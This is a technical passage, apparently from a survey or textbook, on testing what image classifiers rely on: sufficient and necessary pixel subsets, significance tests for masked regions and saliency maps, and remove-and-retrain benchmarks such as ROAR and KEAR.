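ReX, a search tool that Kelly and Chockler also use, tends to return patches, whereas SIS tends to return scattered pixels. ReX divides the image into four parts, masks them in every combination, and subdivides the parts that preserve the prediction. It repeats this from 20 random starting divisions by default and ranks the pixels by how much they contributed. Then it adds pixels to a blank image in that order until the original class is the network's top prediction.

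In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) applied ReX to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 15 networks with weights from early 2024. The average subset covered about 5% of the image for EVA Giant, a transformer with a billion parameters, and 23–25% for three older Inception networks. They suggest that the very small subsets may be a sign of overfitting, but note that a network must cope well with mostly blank images to give the right class from so few pixels. The size of the subset alone therefore doesn't show whether a network focuses on a small part of the image or is highly tolerant of masking.

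The size of the subset also depends on how the pixels are ranked. When Kelly and Chockler ranked them with Grad-CAM's heatmaps, the subset averaged about 2,600 pixels for ResNet50 and about 30,500, or 61% of the image, for Swin-T. With ReX's own ranking, the average across three networks was about 2,200 pixels. A subset may therefore be large only because the ranking put useful pixels too low.

It is also unclear how the size of the subset relates to classification errors. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified CIFAR-10 images than for correctly classified ones. Kelly and colleagues found larger subsets for misclassified ImageNet photographs, by about 2.6% of the image. Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, whereas ReX requires only that the class rank first, at any confidence. The datasets and networks also differed, so the two results do not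 directly contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule.

### Subsets that are both sufficient and necessary

A search for sufficient pixels stops as soon as it has enough of them, even if the rest of the image contains just as much evidence. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines the two requirements in one measure. Let f(x) be the output for the whole image, f_S(x) the average output when S is kept and the rest is replaced by random draws, and f_∅(x) the average when everything is replaced. With S^c for the complement of S, the two errors are

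sufficiency error = |f(x) − f_S(x)|

necessity error = |f_{S^c}(x) − f_∅(x)|

The necessity error is small only if removing S lowers the output to what the network gives for an image with no original content. This is stricter than requiring the predicted class to change. The search minimises w × (sufficiency error) + (1 − w) × (necessity error) over all subsets up to a chosen size, where w is between 0 and 1.

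The network that classifies images from either of two squares shows the benefit of combining the two errors. For a class 1 image, with grey as the only fill, the output is 1 for the whole image and 0 when both squares are grey. Keeping A alone gives 1, so its sufficiency error is 0. Removing A also leaves the output at 1, because B is still there, so its necessity error is 1. With w = 0.5, A and B each score 0.5, and the two together score 0. A search for a sufficient subset would stop at one square, while the combined search returns both if the size limit allows.

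Kelly and Chockler call a subset of pixels "complete" if it is both sufficient and necessary. Their program adds pixels to a blank image in ranked order while masking the same pixels in the original. It stops when the classifier assigns the original class to the growing image with enough confidence and no longer does so for the masked one. This takes about 6 seconds per photograph for ResNet50. Matching the original confidence exactly took about 53% of the image, compared with 4% for sufficiency alone. The complete subset sometimes scores higher than the whole photograph, so some of the extra pixels lower the confidence.

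SEAMS, which Trędowicz and colleagues published in July 2026, replaces the search through subsets with gradual optimisation. Each pixel gets a mask value between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept). The program adjusts these values to minimise

(average squared change in the chosen output) + 2α

where α limits how much of the image the mask can keep. At each step it fills the replaced pixels with a mix of blurred and distorted copies of the photograph, and also shifts, crops and recolours the result. The mask therefore has to work under many small variations. Most mask values end up close to 0 or 1. The full procedure takes 2,000 steps, or about 40 seconds per image, and needs access to the network's gradients, which ReX does not.

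Trędowicz and colleagues tested the rankings by keeping the top 10% of pixels and filling in the rest by interpolation. For the transformer ViT-B/16, the average probability of the class was 74.2% with SEAMS and 56.4% with DAVE, the best of the other methods. This is good evidence that the pixels SEAMS ranks highest keep the class probability high even under a fill that the optimisation did not use. But the test is a poor measure of how small a sufficient subset can be. A run of 50 steps scored 79.6% and a run of 500 scored 73.1%, because longer optimisation produces sparser masks and leaves more of the top 10% without a meaningful order.

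### Showing one network's pixels to another

In cross-testing, the tester selects pixels using one network and shows them to another, as Carter and colleagues did with two copies of ResNet18. Jiang and colleagues did this systematically with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They made a heatmap for one network, restored the highest-ranked areas of a blurred image step by step, and measured the second network's insertion score, rescaled by the formula above. For some pairs of networks, they repeated the test with masked pixels set to zero. The table shows the results for VGG19, an older convolutional network, and ConvNeXt-T, a newer one.

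| Heatmap made for | Tested on | Blurred fill | Zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| VGG19 | ConvNeXt-T | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| ConvNeXt-T | VGG19 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T | 0.95 | 0.68 |

With the blurred fill, each network does best on its own heatmap. ConvNeXt-T does fairly well with the areas chosen for VGG19, but VGG19 does much worse with those chosen for ConvNeXt-T. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older networks use fewer features, probably a subset of those used by newer ones. Another possible explanation is that ConvNeXt-T is better at classifying incomplete images. The rescaling corrects for differences between the networks on whole and fully blurred images, but not on partly blurred ones.

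When removed pixels are set to zero, ConvNeXt-T scores slightly higher on VGG19's heatmap than on its own. A heatmap that accurately ranked the pixels ConvNeXt-T relies on should score at least as high as one made for another network. The score therefore calls for some caution, because it also reflects how well the heatmap method worked.

Transfer was much better here than between the two ResNet18 copies. The datasets and measures differ, but Jiang and colleagues also ranked squares of about 8 by 8 pixels, while Carter and colleagues selected single pixels. A search over single pixels can exploit the peculiarities of one set of weights. Larger areas contain recognisable parts of objects, which several networks may use. Poor transfer of scattered pixels is therefore weak evidence that two networks rely on different parts of the object.

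A tester can also compare the locations of the selected pixels. Kelly and colleagues used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two subsets' sizes. It averaged 0.14 between the subsets for EVA Giant and Inception V4. This is well below the limit set by the subsets' unequal sizes. With average sizes of about 5% and 22% of the image, the coefficient could reach only about 0.38 even if the smaller subset lay entirely inside the larger.

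Some disagreement can come from randomness in the search. Trędowicz and colleagues checked for this by running SEAMS five times on the same network. Pairs of masks from these runs had an overlap of about 0.6, measured as shared pixels divided by all pixels in either mask, while the overlap between ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny was 0.13. Randomness in the search therefore explains only a small part of the difference between the two networks. The rest may not come from their designs, however, because two training runs of one design can also differ, and the five SEAMS runs didn't test for this because they all used the same weights.

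Networks that rely on overlapping pixels do not necessarily use the same features either. In one photograph from Kelly and colleagues, EVA and a ConvNeXt network had pixel subsets of similar size and position. EVA classified them as "home theater" and ConvNeXt as "television".

### Several sufficient subsets in one image

SIS can also look for more than one subset. After finding one, the program masks it and searches the remaining pixels, so the subsets don't overlap. It stops when the remaining pixels no longer reach the threshold. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) shows three sufficient subsets for a single photograph, and proves that deciding whether a different one exists is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. A search that finds one subset therefore doesn't rule out others.

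*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that about 30% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs had more than one sufficient set of patches, when any two sets could share at most one of the 49 patches. A set was sufficient if the network, shown only those patches, kept at least 90% of its confidence for the whole image. Average counts can hide large differences between networks. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a single photograph had 50 sufficient sets for one transformer and 3 to 19 for the other networks.

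A successful preservation test shows that the part kept is sufficient for the classification. If a dog's head and its legs are each sufficient for "dog", the test would succeed on either one, so success with the head would not show that the network recognises dogs by the head alone. Masking only the head would probably change nothing, as with masking one of the two squares.

A necessary subset has to disrupt both routes. Suppose the output is 0.9 for the whole image, 0.1 with everything masked, and above 0.5 whenever the whole head is visible. If removing a subset N brings the output below 0.5, then N must include part of the head, because otherwise the head would still be fully visible and the output would stay above 0.5. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proves the general version of this argument. The argument requires the head to stay sufficient as more of the true image is added,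 which is not guaranteed in real networks, as we saw with the ladybug that became a newt.

The tester can check for redundancy by masking the parts separately and together. Suppose accuracy on dogs is 90% for whole images, 85% with heads masked, 86% with legs masked and 40% with both masked. The separate losses are 5 and 4 points, but the joint loss is 50, so 41 points are lost only when both parts are missing. Masking random regions of the same combined size would show how much of this extra loss comes from masking a larger area.

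Across a dataset, the tester can report how often the head is sufficient and how often it is necessary. If the head is sufficient in 70% of the photographs and necessary in 15%, the network can classify most of these dogs from the head alone but seldom needs it.

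## Significance tests for one trained network

When masking a region lowers a network's accuracy by a few points, the drop may be due to which images the tester happened to use. A significance test limits how often a tester mistakes such a chance drop for evidence that the network relies on the region.

### Null hypotheses and p-values

A null hypothesis is a precise statement that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Before the test, the tester chooses a significance level α, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if p is at or below it. A p-value is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true,

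P(p ≤ α) ≤ α for every α between 0 and 1.

A tester who uses valid p-values and a level of 0.05 makes a Type I error in at most 5% of the tests where the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

In an earlier example, masking a region turned 60 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. The null hypothesis is that a changed answer is equally likely to go either way. Under that hypothesis, the 80 changes are like 80 tosses of a fair coin, and the chance of 60 or more heads is about 4 in a million. If only eight answers had changed, six for the worse and two for the better, the ratio would be the same but the p-value would be 37/256, or about 0.14.

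A small p-value here makes chance in the choice of images an unlikely explanation, but the network may still be reacting to the fill. To include a control region in the test, the tester masks the hypothesised feature in one copy of each image and the control region in another. The null hypothesis is that, among images where only one of the two masks causes an error, each mask is equally likely to be the cause.

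### Testing one box in one image

A single photograph offers no sample of images, and a trained network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, take the randomness from the replacements instead. Their test of a box S works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original image and record its score t for the predicted class.
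2. Have an inpainting model fill the box K times with different content, leaving the rest of the image alone.
3. Run the network on each filled image and record the scores.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of filled images that score at least t) / (K + 1).

The null hypothesis is that the original score comes from the same distribution as the replacement scores, or from one that tends to give lower scores. If the distributions are the same, the original is equally likely to take any rank. With 99 replacements there are 100 scores, so the original has a 5% chance of being among the top five. The p-value is the number of scores at least as high as the original, including the original itself, divided by 100. If four replacements match or exceed the original, p is 0.05. If none do, p is 0.01, the lowest value that 99 replacements can give.

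Statisticians would more commonly test whether the output is independent of the box given the rest of the image. Burns and colleagues point out that this null hypothesis is useless for a neural network, because the output is a fixed function of all the pixels and almost any change to the box alters it at least slightly. Their own null hypothesis is false only if the box's original content gives a surprisingly high score.

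Whether the score is surprising depends on the inpainting model. If the model produced the ideal replacement described earlier, the original content would be another draw from the same distribution, and the null hypothesis would be true. At a level of 0.05, the test would then flag at most 5% of images, even if the network relied entirely on the box. The ideal replacement for measuring expected loss is therefore unsuitable for this test, which needs a model that leaves the feature out, for example by filling a dog-shaped hole with grass. Burns and colleagues ask for fills that are "uninformative" but still realistic, to limit distribution shift.

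*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) uses draws that fit the visible pixels. The test compares two sets of images, one that keeps the region's content and one that redraws it, and it can also redraw other regions in both sets. This can reveal redundant regions. In the example with two squares that always match, the tester can keep a white A and redraw only B, which gives a white B every time. Redrawing both squares gives two black ones half the time. The network that uses either square outputs class 1 for every image in the first set and half the images in the second, so the test can detect A. However, a network that uses only B gives the same outputs, so the test would wrongly report that it relies on A.

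### Several boxes and Inception v3

When a tester checks many boxes, some will pass by chance, so Burns and colleagues control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the boxes selected. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the N p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most iα/N, where α is the target rate, and selects the boxes with the i smallest p-values. With 99 replacements per box, no p-value can be below 0.01, so with 222 boxes and a target rate of 0.2, the procedure selects either no boxes or at least 12.

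That test would take almost 22,000 inpainted images. For Inception v3, the convolutional network that Carter and colleagues also tested, Burns and colleagues used a faster method with one replacement per box. Let z be the original score minus the score after replacement. If a box doesn't matter, z is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative differences indicates how many large positive ones arose by chance. The method selects boxes with z ≥ z*, where z* is the smallest threshold that satisfies

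(1 + number of boxes with z ≤ −z*) / (number of boxes with z ≥ z*) ≤ α

If 20 boxes have a difference of at least 3 and three have a difference of −3 or lower, the ratio is 4/20, which just meets a target of 0.2.

Burns and colleagues ran this test on 50 ImageNet images with a target of 0.2. They drew 222 boxes by hand around objects, parts of objects and background, and the test selected 72 of them. It also selected 50 of 169 boxes placed by an object detector or at random. In a photograph of two impalas, it selected only the one on the right, while LIME highlighted only the one on the left. Replacing the right-hand impala sharply lowered the probability of "impala", and replacing the left-hand one barely changed it.

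A false discovery rate of 0.2 would mean that roughly 14 of the 72 hand-drawn boxes were false positives. When several boxes come from the same image, the proven limit on the rate loosens to α times the largest number of boxes in any image. With 222 boxes in 50 images, at least one image has five or more, so at α = 0.2 the limit is at least 1, which any rate satisfies. Better evidence comes from simulations with known answers, where the rate exceeded 0.2 in only one setting, at 0.212.

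The same simulations show that a non-significant result can be very weak evidence that an input doesn't matter. With 100 replacements, the rank test found 98% of the inputs that mattered to a neural network when the inputs were independent, and 72% when they were correlated. It found none of the inputs that mattered to a function with sharp thresholds when the inputs were correlated.

The image results were also sensitive to small changes. Burns and colleagues moved the automatically placed boxes diagonally by one pixel, in each of four directions, and repeated the test. Across pairs of runs, an average of 75% of the boxes selected in either run were selected in both. A one-pixel shift hardly changes what a box covers, so many of these selections probably depended on details of the fill.

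The network recognised an airship in one photograph with a probability of 0.970. Replacing the airship lowered this to 0.052, and replacing a patch of sky lowered it to 0.811. The test selected the sky as important too, because the inpainting model had filled the patch with something unrealistic. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) uses the same rank formula to test relationships in data, and explains that the Type I error rate is guaranteed to stay within the chosen level only if the replacement distribution is exactly right. Otherwise the rate can exceed that level by an amount that depends on the generative model's error. The tester has to look at the filled images, because a bad fill can't be detected from the p-value.

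### Features measured from the image

A tester can't mask an object's position, because position is not a set of pixels, and can't make a skin lesion less symmetric without also changing its area, border or colour. But the tester can measure such features in many images and test whether the network's output varies with them.

Simply correlating a feature with the network's output would be misleading. If ships usually appear low in the picture, a network that recognises hulls will give its highest "ship" scores to pictures with an object low in the frame, even if it ignores position. *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020) proposes comparing only images with the same label. The null hypothesis is that, once the label is known, the feature provides no further information about the output.

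A check of the method used noisy images of a box or a cross. Seven small patterns of pixels appeared in every box and in no cross, and the network had a single filter, so it could detect only one of them. The strength of each pattern explained at least 97% of the variation in the output. Within each class, only the noise varied, and the output followed the noise in the pattern that the filter detected. The p-value was 0.000 to three decimals for that pattern and between 0.384 and 0.980 for the other six.

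Reimers and colleagues then tested two networks on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. The table shows the number of classes for which each feature was significant at the 0.001 level.

| Feature of the object | ML-GCN | SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |

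If the test is valid, eighty tests at this level should give 0.08 false positives on average, so chance can't explain most of these results. ML-GCN's training included random left-right flips, which would explain why being in the left or right half of the image mattered for only one class, "mouse". Flips don't change how far an object is from the centre, which may be why horizontal position mattered for more classes.

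The vertical results are harder to interpret because a kite high in the picture is probably also far away and small, and the test accounts for the label but not for size. Vertical position could therefore be significant for a network that responds only to size. Area was not significant for "toaster" and "hairdryer", but each appeared in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267 per class, so the test may have lacked power.

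Low power may also explain a null result on sparrows. Reimers and colleagues tested a network that distinguishes white-crowned from white-throated sparrows, using the area and colour of the throat markings and of the yellow patches near the eyes. They used only 120 images, and the four p-values ranged from 0.330 to 0.446. They conclude that these features are not relevant to the classifier, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

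For skin lesions, Reimers and colleagues counted the axes about which each lesion's outline was roughly symmetric. They present this as an experiment on the HAM10000 image set, but ran the test on the validation set of the ISIC 2017 competition. The p-value was 0.022 for the network's score for seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth, and 0.632 for its melanoma score. They conclude that the network uses symmetry only for keratosis. The evidence for keratosis is modest, since 0.022 is just below the threshold of 0.025 obtained by dividing 0.05 between the two tests. The high p-value for melanoma doesn't show that the network doesn't use symmetry there.

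Shah and Peters proved that no test of conditional independence works reliably for every distribution. For this reason, Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues used three different tests in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (2023), which they ran on 194 drone images of cauliflowers. The network's predictions depended on the diameter of the head, which farmers also judge by, and on the recording date. After an adjustment based on saliency maps, the tests no longer detected a dependence on the date, but they still detected one on image brightness, which is related to the date.

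### Auditing several concepts together

A tester can reduce this confusion between related features by accounting for them all at once. *ICON decomposition* measures how much of the variation in each layer of a network is explained by each concept, given the other concepts and the outcome. When two concepts overlap, the method assigns the shared part to the one that contributes more. It also reports the share of variation that no concept explains. The method doesn't test whether these shares are statistically significant, so the study used separate tests to check them.

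One of its networks predicted age from brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. The audit covered 30 concepts, from blood pressure to scanner settings. Age explained about 77% of the variation in the output, the other concepts together explained less than 1%, and about 22% remained unexplained. Linear probes, which test only whether a concept can be predicted from a layer, ranked employment status highest after age.

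To check these results, the researchers took the top five concepts from each method, which gave eight distinct concepts. For each concept, they tried to draw two groups of participants with the same distribution of ages. In one group, the concept kept its natural correlation with age, and in the other, the sampling removed that correlation. If the network used the concept as a stand-in for age, its error should be larger in the group without the correlation. For the six concepts where this matching was possible, the average error changed by less than 0.07 years, and no difference was significant. Matching failed for employment status because, for example, the youngest age groups contained no retired people.

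They also ran a conditional independence test on 3,738 participants. The test predicts both the network's output and the concept under test from age and the other seven concepts, then checks whether the two sets of errors are related. At a significance level of 0.05/8, it found that the output depended on the date of the scan, reaction time in a card game and frequency of drinking. These were ICON's top three concepts after age, but each explained no more than 0.4% of the variation in the output. With thousands of participants, even a tiny dependence can be statistically significant.

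ICON found a much larger shortcut in a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Sex explained more of the network's output than any other concept. A network trained on a sample in which sex was unrelated to drinking reached only 53.3% accuracy.

### Regions chosen from a saliency map

All of these tests require the tester to propose a feature. Someone may instead see a bright patch on a saliency map and want to know whether it marks anything real. An ordinary p-value would be too small because it assumes the region was fixed in advance. The network selected the region from the same image, possibly because random noise made that area look unusual, and the test then counts the same noise as evidence. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) makes a similar objection to Burns and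 colleagues' boxes, since a person or an object detector used the image to choose most of them.

Selective inference corrects for the choice by calculating how often chance would produce a difference at least this large among images for which the map highlights the same region. Suppose z measures how unusual a region is and follows a standard normal distribution when only noise is present. The map highlights the region only if z is above 1.5 or below −1.5, and the tester observes z = 2. The ordinary p-value is the probability that z is at least 2 or at most −2, which is 0.046. But the tester would not have tested the region if z had been between −1.5 and 1.5, which has a probability of about 87% when only noise is present. Dividing 0.046 by the remaining probability of 0.134 gives a selective p-value of 0.34.

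For a real network, it is hard to find out which images would lead to the same highlighted region. Miwa and colleagues vary the scan along a single line, so that only the measured difference changes. Many convolutional networks are built from piecewise-linear functions, so a program can calculate exactly where along this line the highlighted region changes. The selective p-value uses only the stretches where the region is the same as in the original scan. In *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023) explain that adding further conditions makes the calculation easier and still controls Type I errors, but reduces power.

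Miwa and colleagues applied the correction to brain scans with and without tumours. In one scan without a tumour, the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.46, so the highlighted region was no longer significant. In a scan with a tumour, the highlighted region remained significant, with a p-value of 0.0015.

The test that gave 0.46 compares the patient's scan with a reference scan of a healthy brain. It treats each pixel value as a true signal plus random noise from a normal distribution with a known spread. If M is the highlighted region, s_i the true signal at pixel i in the patient's scan and r_i the true signal at the same position in the reference, the null hypothesis is

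s_i = r_i for every pixel i in M.

Under this null hypothesis, the two scans have identical pixel values throughout the region, apart from noise. Another version requires only that their averages over the region be equal. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) uses no reference scan. Its null hypothesis is that the average brightness is the same inside and outside the region.

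None of these hypotheses involves the network's prediction. The network only determines which pixels to compare, so the test does not show whether the network relies on them. Suppose a network always outputs "healthy", but its map highlights a tumour. The p-value may be tiny because the tumour looks different from healthy tissue, even though masking it would not change the output. Conversely, a network may classify a brain as healthy because of a region that looks the same as in the reference scan. The p-value would then usually be large, although masking the region could change the prediction.

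To test whether a network relies on a feature, the tester can choose the feature from the saliency maps of one set of scans and mask it in another set. Shiraishi and colleagues (2023) note that splitting the data this way reduces power, because each part is smaller, and that the result describes a group of images rather than one patient's scan.

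## Retraining on images with pixels removed

A retraining test avoids distribution shift by training a new network on masked images, as Carter and colleagues did with their 5% subsets. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), to grade attribution methods.

### Remove and retrain

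The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use an attribution method to score and rank the pixels of every training and test image.
3. Overwrite the top-ranked share of each image, such as 90%, with the mean colour.
4. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the masked training images.
5. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with randomly chosen pixels, and compare.

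If a pixel ranking is good, removing the top-ranked pixels and retraining should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels and retraining. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings on three datasets, removing five different fractions of the pixels and training five models for each combination. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and masks the rest. The two tests took about 2,700 training runs in total.

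The table shows some of their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where accuracy on whole images was 76.7%. The gradient ranking scores each pixel by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in it. Guided Backprop is a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients and VarGrad takes their variance.

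| Ranking | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.1% | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge detector | 71.6% | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 71.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided Backprop | 71.2% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 41.6% | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 39.2% | 10.4% | 53.4% |

Three popular methods (the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than random removal. The new networks kept more accuracy without these methods' top pixels than without random ones. Only the methods that combine squared or varying gradients did much better than random removal.

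Removing a random 90% of the pixels without retraining the classifier cut accuracy to 0.5%. Most of that loss came from distribution shift, as in Carter and colleagues' experiments.

Researchers still use ROAR. In 2026, Kim and colleagues reported that removing the half of the pixels ranked highest by their attribution method lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, a larger drop than rival methods produced.

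### A different network

Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to illustrate the benefit of retraining. Each example had 16 numbers, and only four contained the signal that determined the label. They ranked the other 12 as most important, the worst possible ranking, and removed the numbers in that order. A linear model with fixed weights lost accuracy quickly, but with retraining, accuracy held steady until they started removing the four informative numbers.

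They attribute the early fall to a flaw in the test without retraining. But all 16 numbers share a source of noise, and a least-squares model uses the 12 uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the signal, so the fixed model did rely on them. Retraining shows only that a model can work without them, because the four informative numbers are enough to cancel the noise.

The same thing can happen with images, because the new network may learn from pixels that the old one ignored. In the example with two squares, retraining restored accuracy to 100% although the first network had relied entirely on A. Shah and colleagues define what a retraining test estimates. For a network design M and a masking rule A, it is

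max over all f in M of P(f(X masked by A) = Y)

or the best accuracy that any network of that design can reach on the masked images. The original network's weights affect this quantity only through the ranking. Shah and colleagues consider it a key shortcoming of ROAR that nobody knows which features the original network learned.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network is not the one under study. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't fall, the network may not have used those pixels, or other pixels may contain the same information.

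Accuracy after retraining also depends on the shape of the removed area, which weakens a fall in accuracy as evidence that the classifier relied on the removed pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of each photograph in a dataset of 200 bird species, without using any information about a network to choose what to remove. Retrained accuracy was 62% when they removed scattered random pixels and 5% when they removed one random rectangle.

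They also blurred the attribution maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it makes the removed areas more compact. It lowered retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as an improvement under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' success may come from the shape of what they remove. This is another reason to use control regions of the same size and shape rather than scattered pixels.

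Song and colleagues use a two-pixel example to prove that ROAR can give a better score to an attribution map that contains no information about the network than to a correct one. The first pixel determines the label, and the second is random. The correct map identifies the pixel that each network relies on, which varies between networks. The map with the better score ranks the first pixel higher for every network.

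### Information left behind

In November 2025, Cai and colleagues offered an explanation for the poor results of popular methods. ROAR assumes that removing the most important pixels leaves almost no information about the label, but a new network can learn from whatever remains, which they call residual information.

One source is redundancy. For the network that reads only square A, an accurate attribution method gives B a low score, so ROAR leaves B in place.

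Another source is the sign of the scores. A pixel gets a positive score if it raises the network's output for a class and a negative score if it lowers that output. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so it removes pixels with large negative scores last, even though they can be highly informative. Cai and colleagues call this the sign issue.

Suppose a network distinguishes 7s from 1s. Every digit has a stem, and 7s also have a bar across the top. A bar adds 2 to the network's score for 7, and a stem adds 1 to its score for 1. In a picture of a 7, the bar gets a positive attribution score and the stem a negative one, because the stem is evidence for 1. The background is black, and removed pixels are also replaced with black.

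| Digit | Positive pixels | Negative pixels | Left after removing the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Bar | Stem | Stem |
| 1 | Stem | None | Nothing |

A new network can classify these images with 100% accuracy by outputting 7 whenever there is a stem. In the original images, both digits had a stem, so the stem did not distinguish them. That accuracy is the worst possible result under ROAR, even though the attribution scores were correct.

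With more classes, the shared part may already be informative, and removal makes it more so. Suppose all ten digits are equally common and only 1s and 7s have stems. The probability that a digit with a stem is a 7 is then 0.5 before removal and 1 afterwards. The mutual information between the stem and whether the digit is a 7, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, rises from 0.27 to 0.47 bits. Cai and colleagues derive such an increase for shared features in general, although their proof relies on an approximation. They also show MNIST images in which removing the top-scored pixels makes a 7 look like a 1 and a 9 look like a 4.

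Negative scores on an object can be correct. Networks usually convert the raw scores for each class into probabilities that add up to 1, so a pixel can raise the raw score for the right class and still lower its probability. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" both start with a raw score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. If a patch of fur adds 1 to the raw score for "dog" and 2 to the raw score for "wolf", the probability of "dog" falls to 0.27.

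### Ranking by magnitude or keeping the top pixels

The simplest remedy is |ROAR|, which ranks pixels by the size of their scores and ignores the sign. In the example, it removes both the bar and the stem, so all the images are black and accuracy falls to 50%. Hooker and colleagues had also tried this by squaring the scores, and all three popular methods then slightly outperformed random removal. This supports the explanation that signs were a problem, but the small improvement suggests they were not the only one. |ROAR| still leaves redundant pixels in place if their scores are low.

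Cai and colleagues' other remedy, KEAR (KEep And Retrain), keeps the top-scored pixels and masks the rest. In the example, 7s keep the bar and 1s keep the stem, so the new network can reach 100% accuracy, which is a good result in this test. Redundancy does less harm because the test no longer requires the other pixels to be uninformative.

Hooker and colleagues had run this test and found it much worse than ROAR at telling methods apart. Cai and colleagues reply that the differences under ROAR looked larger because the comparison mixed signed scores, which suffer from the sign issue under ROAR, with squared scores, which don't. The ImageNet table above shows the change they describe, since Integrated Gradients is worse than random when its top pixels are removed but better than random when they are kept.

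The shape of the mask may also explain such reversals. Rong and colleagues found that their two removal orders disagreed equally whether or not the model was retrained. The correlation between the two orders was −0.01 when removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour and 0.61 when they were interpolated. Masks that reveal the class also affect KEAR, and are covered in a separate section below.

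### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

Full retraining is slow and discards the original network. KAFT (Keep And Fine-Tune) instead starts from the original weights and continues training on images that show only the top-scored pixels. KAFT-C updates only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores.

Cai and colleagues tested these variants on small networks with 90% of the pixels masked. The table gives accuracy with pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, followed in brackets by accuracy with pixels chosen at random. Lower accuracy is better for ROAR, and higher is better for the others. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes.

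| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 97.0% (78.6%) | 79.5% (63.3%) | 60.7% (60.2%) |
| KEAR | 99.0% (78.6%) | 83.9% (63.3%) | 72.0% (60.2%) |
| KAFT | 99.0% (56.0%) | 70.0% (42.2%) | 42.6% (33.9%) |
| KAFT-C | 96.5% (32.9%) | 31.6% (19.1%) | 36.3% (15.3%) |

Integrated Gradients doesn't beat random pixel selection in any column of the table under ROAR, but does in all of them under the other three tests. In one case that Cai and colleagues illustrate, accuracy was over 20 points higher with KEAR than with ROAR, and with |ROAR| it was 6 points lower than with random removal. The gaps between KEAR and ROAR in the table are much smaller, at about 2, 4 and 11 points.

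Integrated Gradients comes first in Cai and colleagues' tests, as they expected from its theory, and they count this in favour of the tests. This reasoning is partly circular, because the tests are supposed to establish which method works. The expectation also failed on Swin-T, a transformer trained on ImageNet. With a tenth of the pixels kept, KAFT-C gave 9.9% for Integrated Gradients, 8.0% for random pixels, and 42.9% for a version of Integrated Gradients that adds noise along the path.

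They suggest that opposing effects may cancel out along the straight path from the baseline. For the function (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of zero, even though setting either input alone to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1.

KAFT-C also needs far less computation than KEAR. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the epochs (passes through those images), it processes a hundredth as many images. In the small experiments, Cai and colleagues always used ten epochs for KAFT-C, while full training took 30 on MNIST, 80 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on STL-10. KAFT-C therefore processed about 1/30 as many images as KEAR on MNIST, 1/80 on CIFAR-10 and 1/300 on STL-10.

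KAFT-C keeps the earlier layers fixed, so its results reflect the original network more closely than KEAR results do. If accuracy is high, those layers still extract useful features from the remaining pixels. But the new head may use features that the original head ignored, so even KAFT-C doesn't measure reliance directly.

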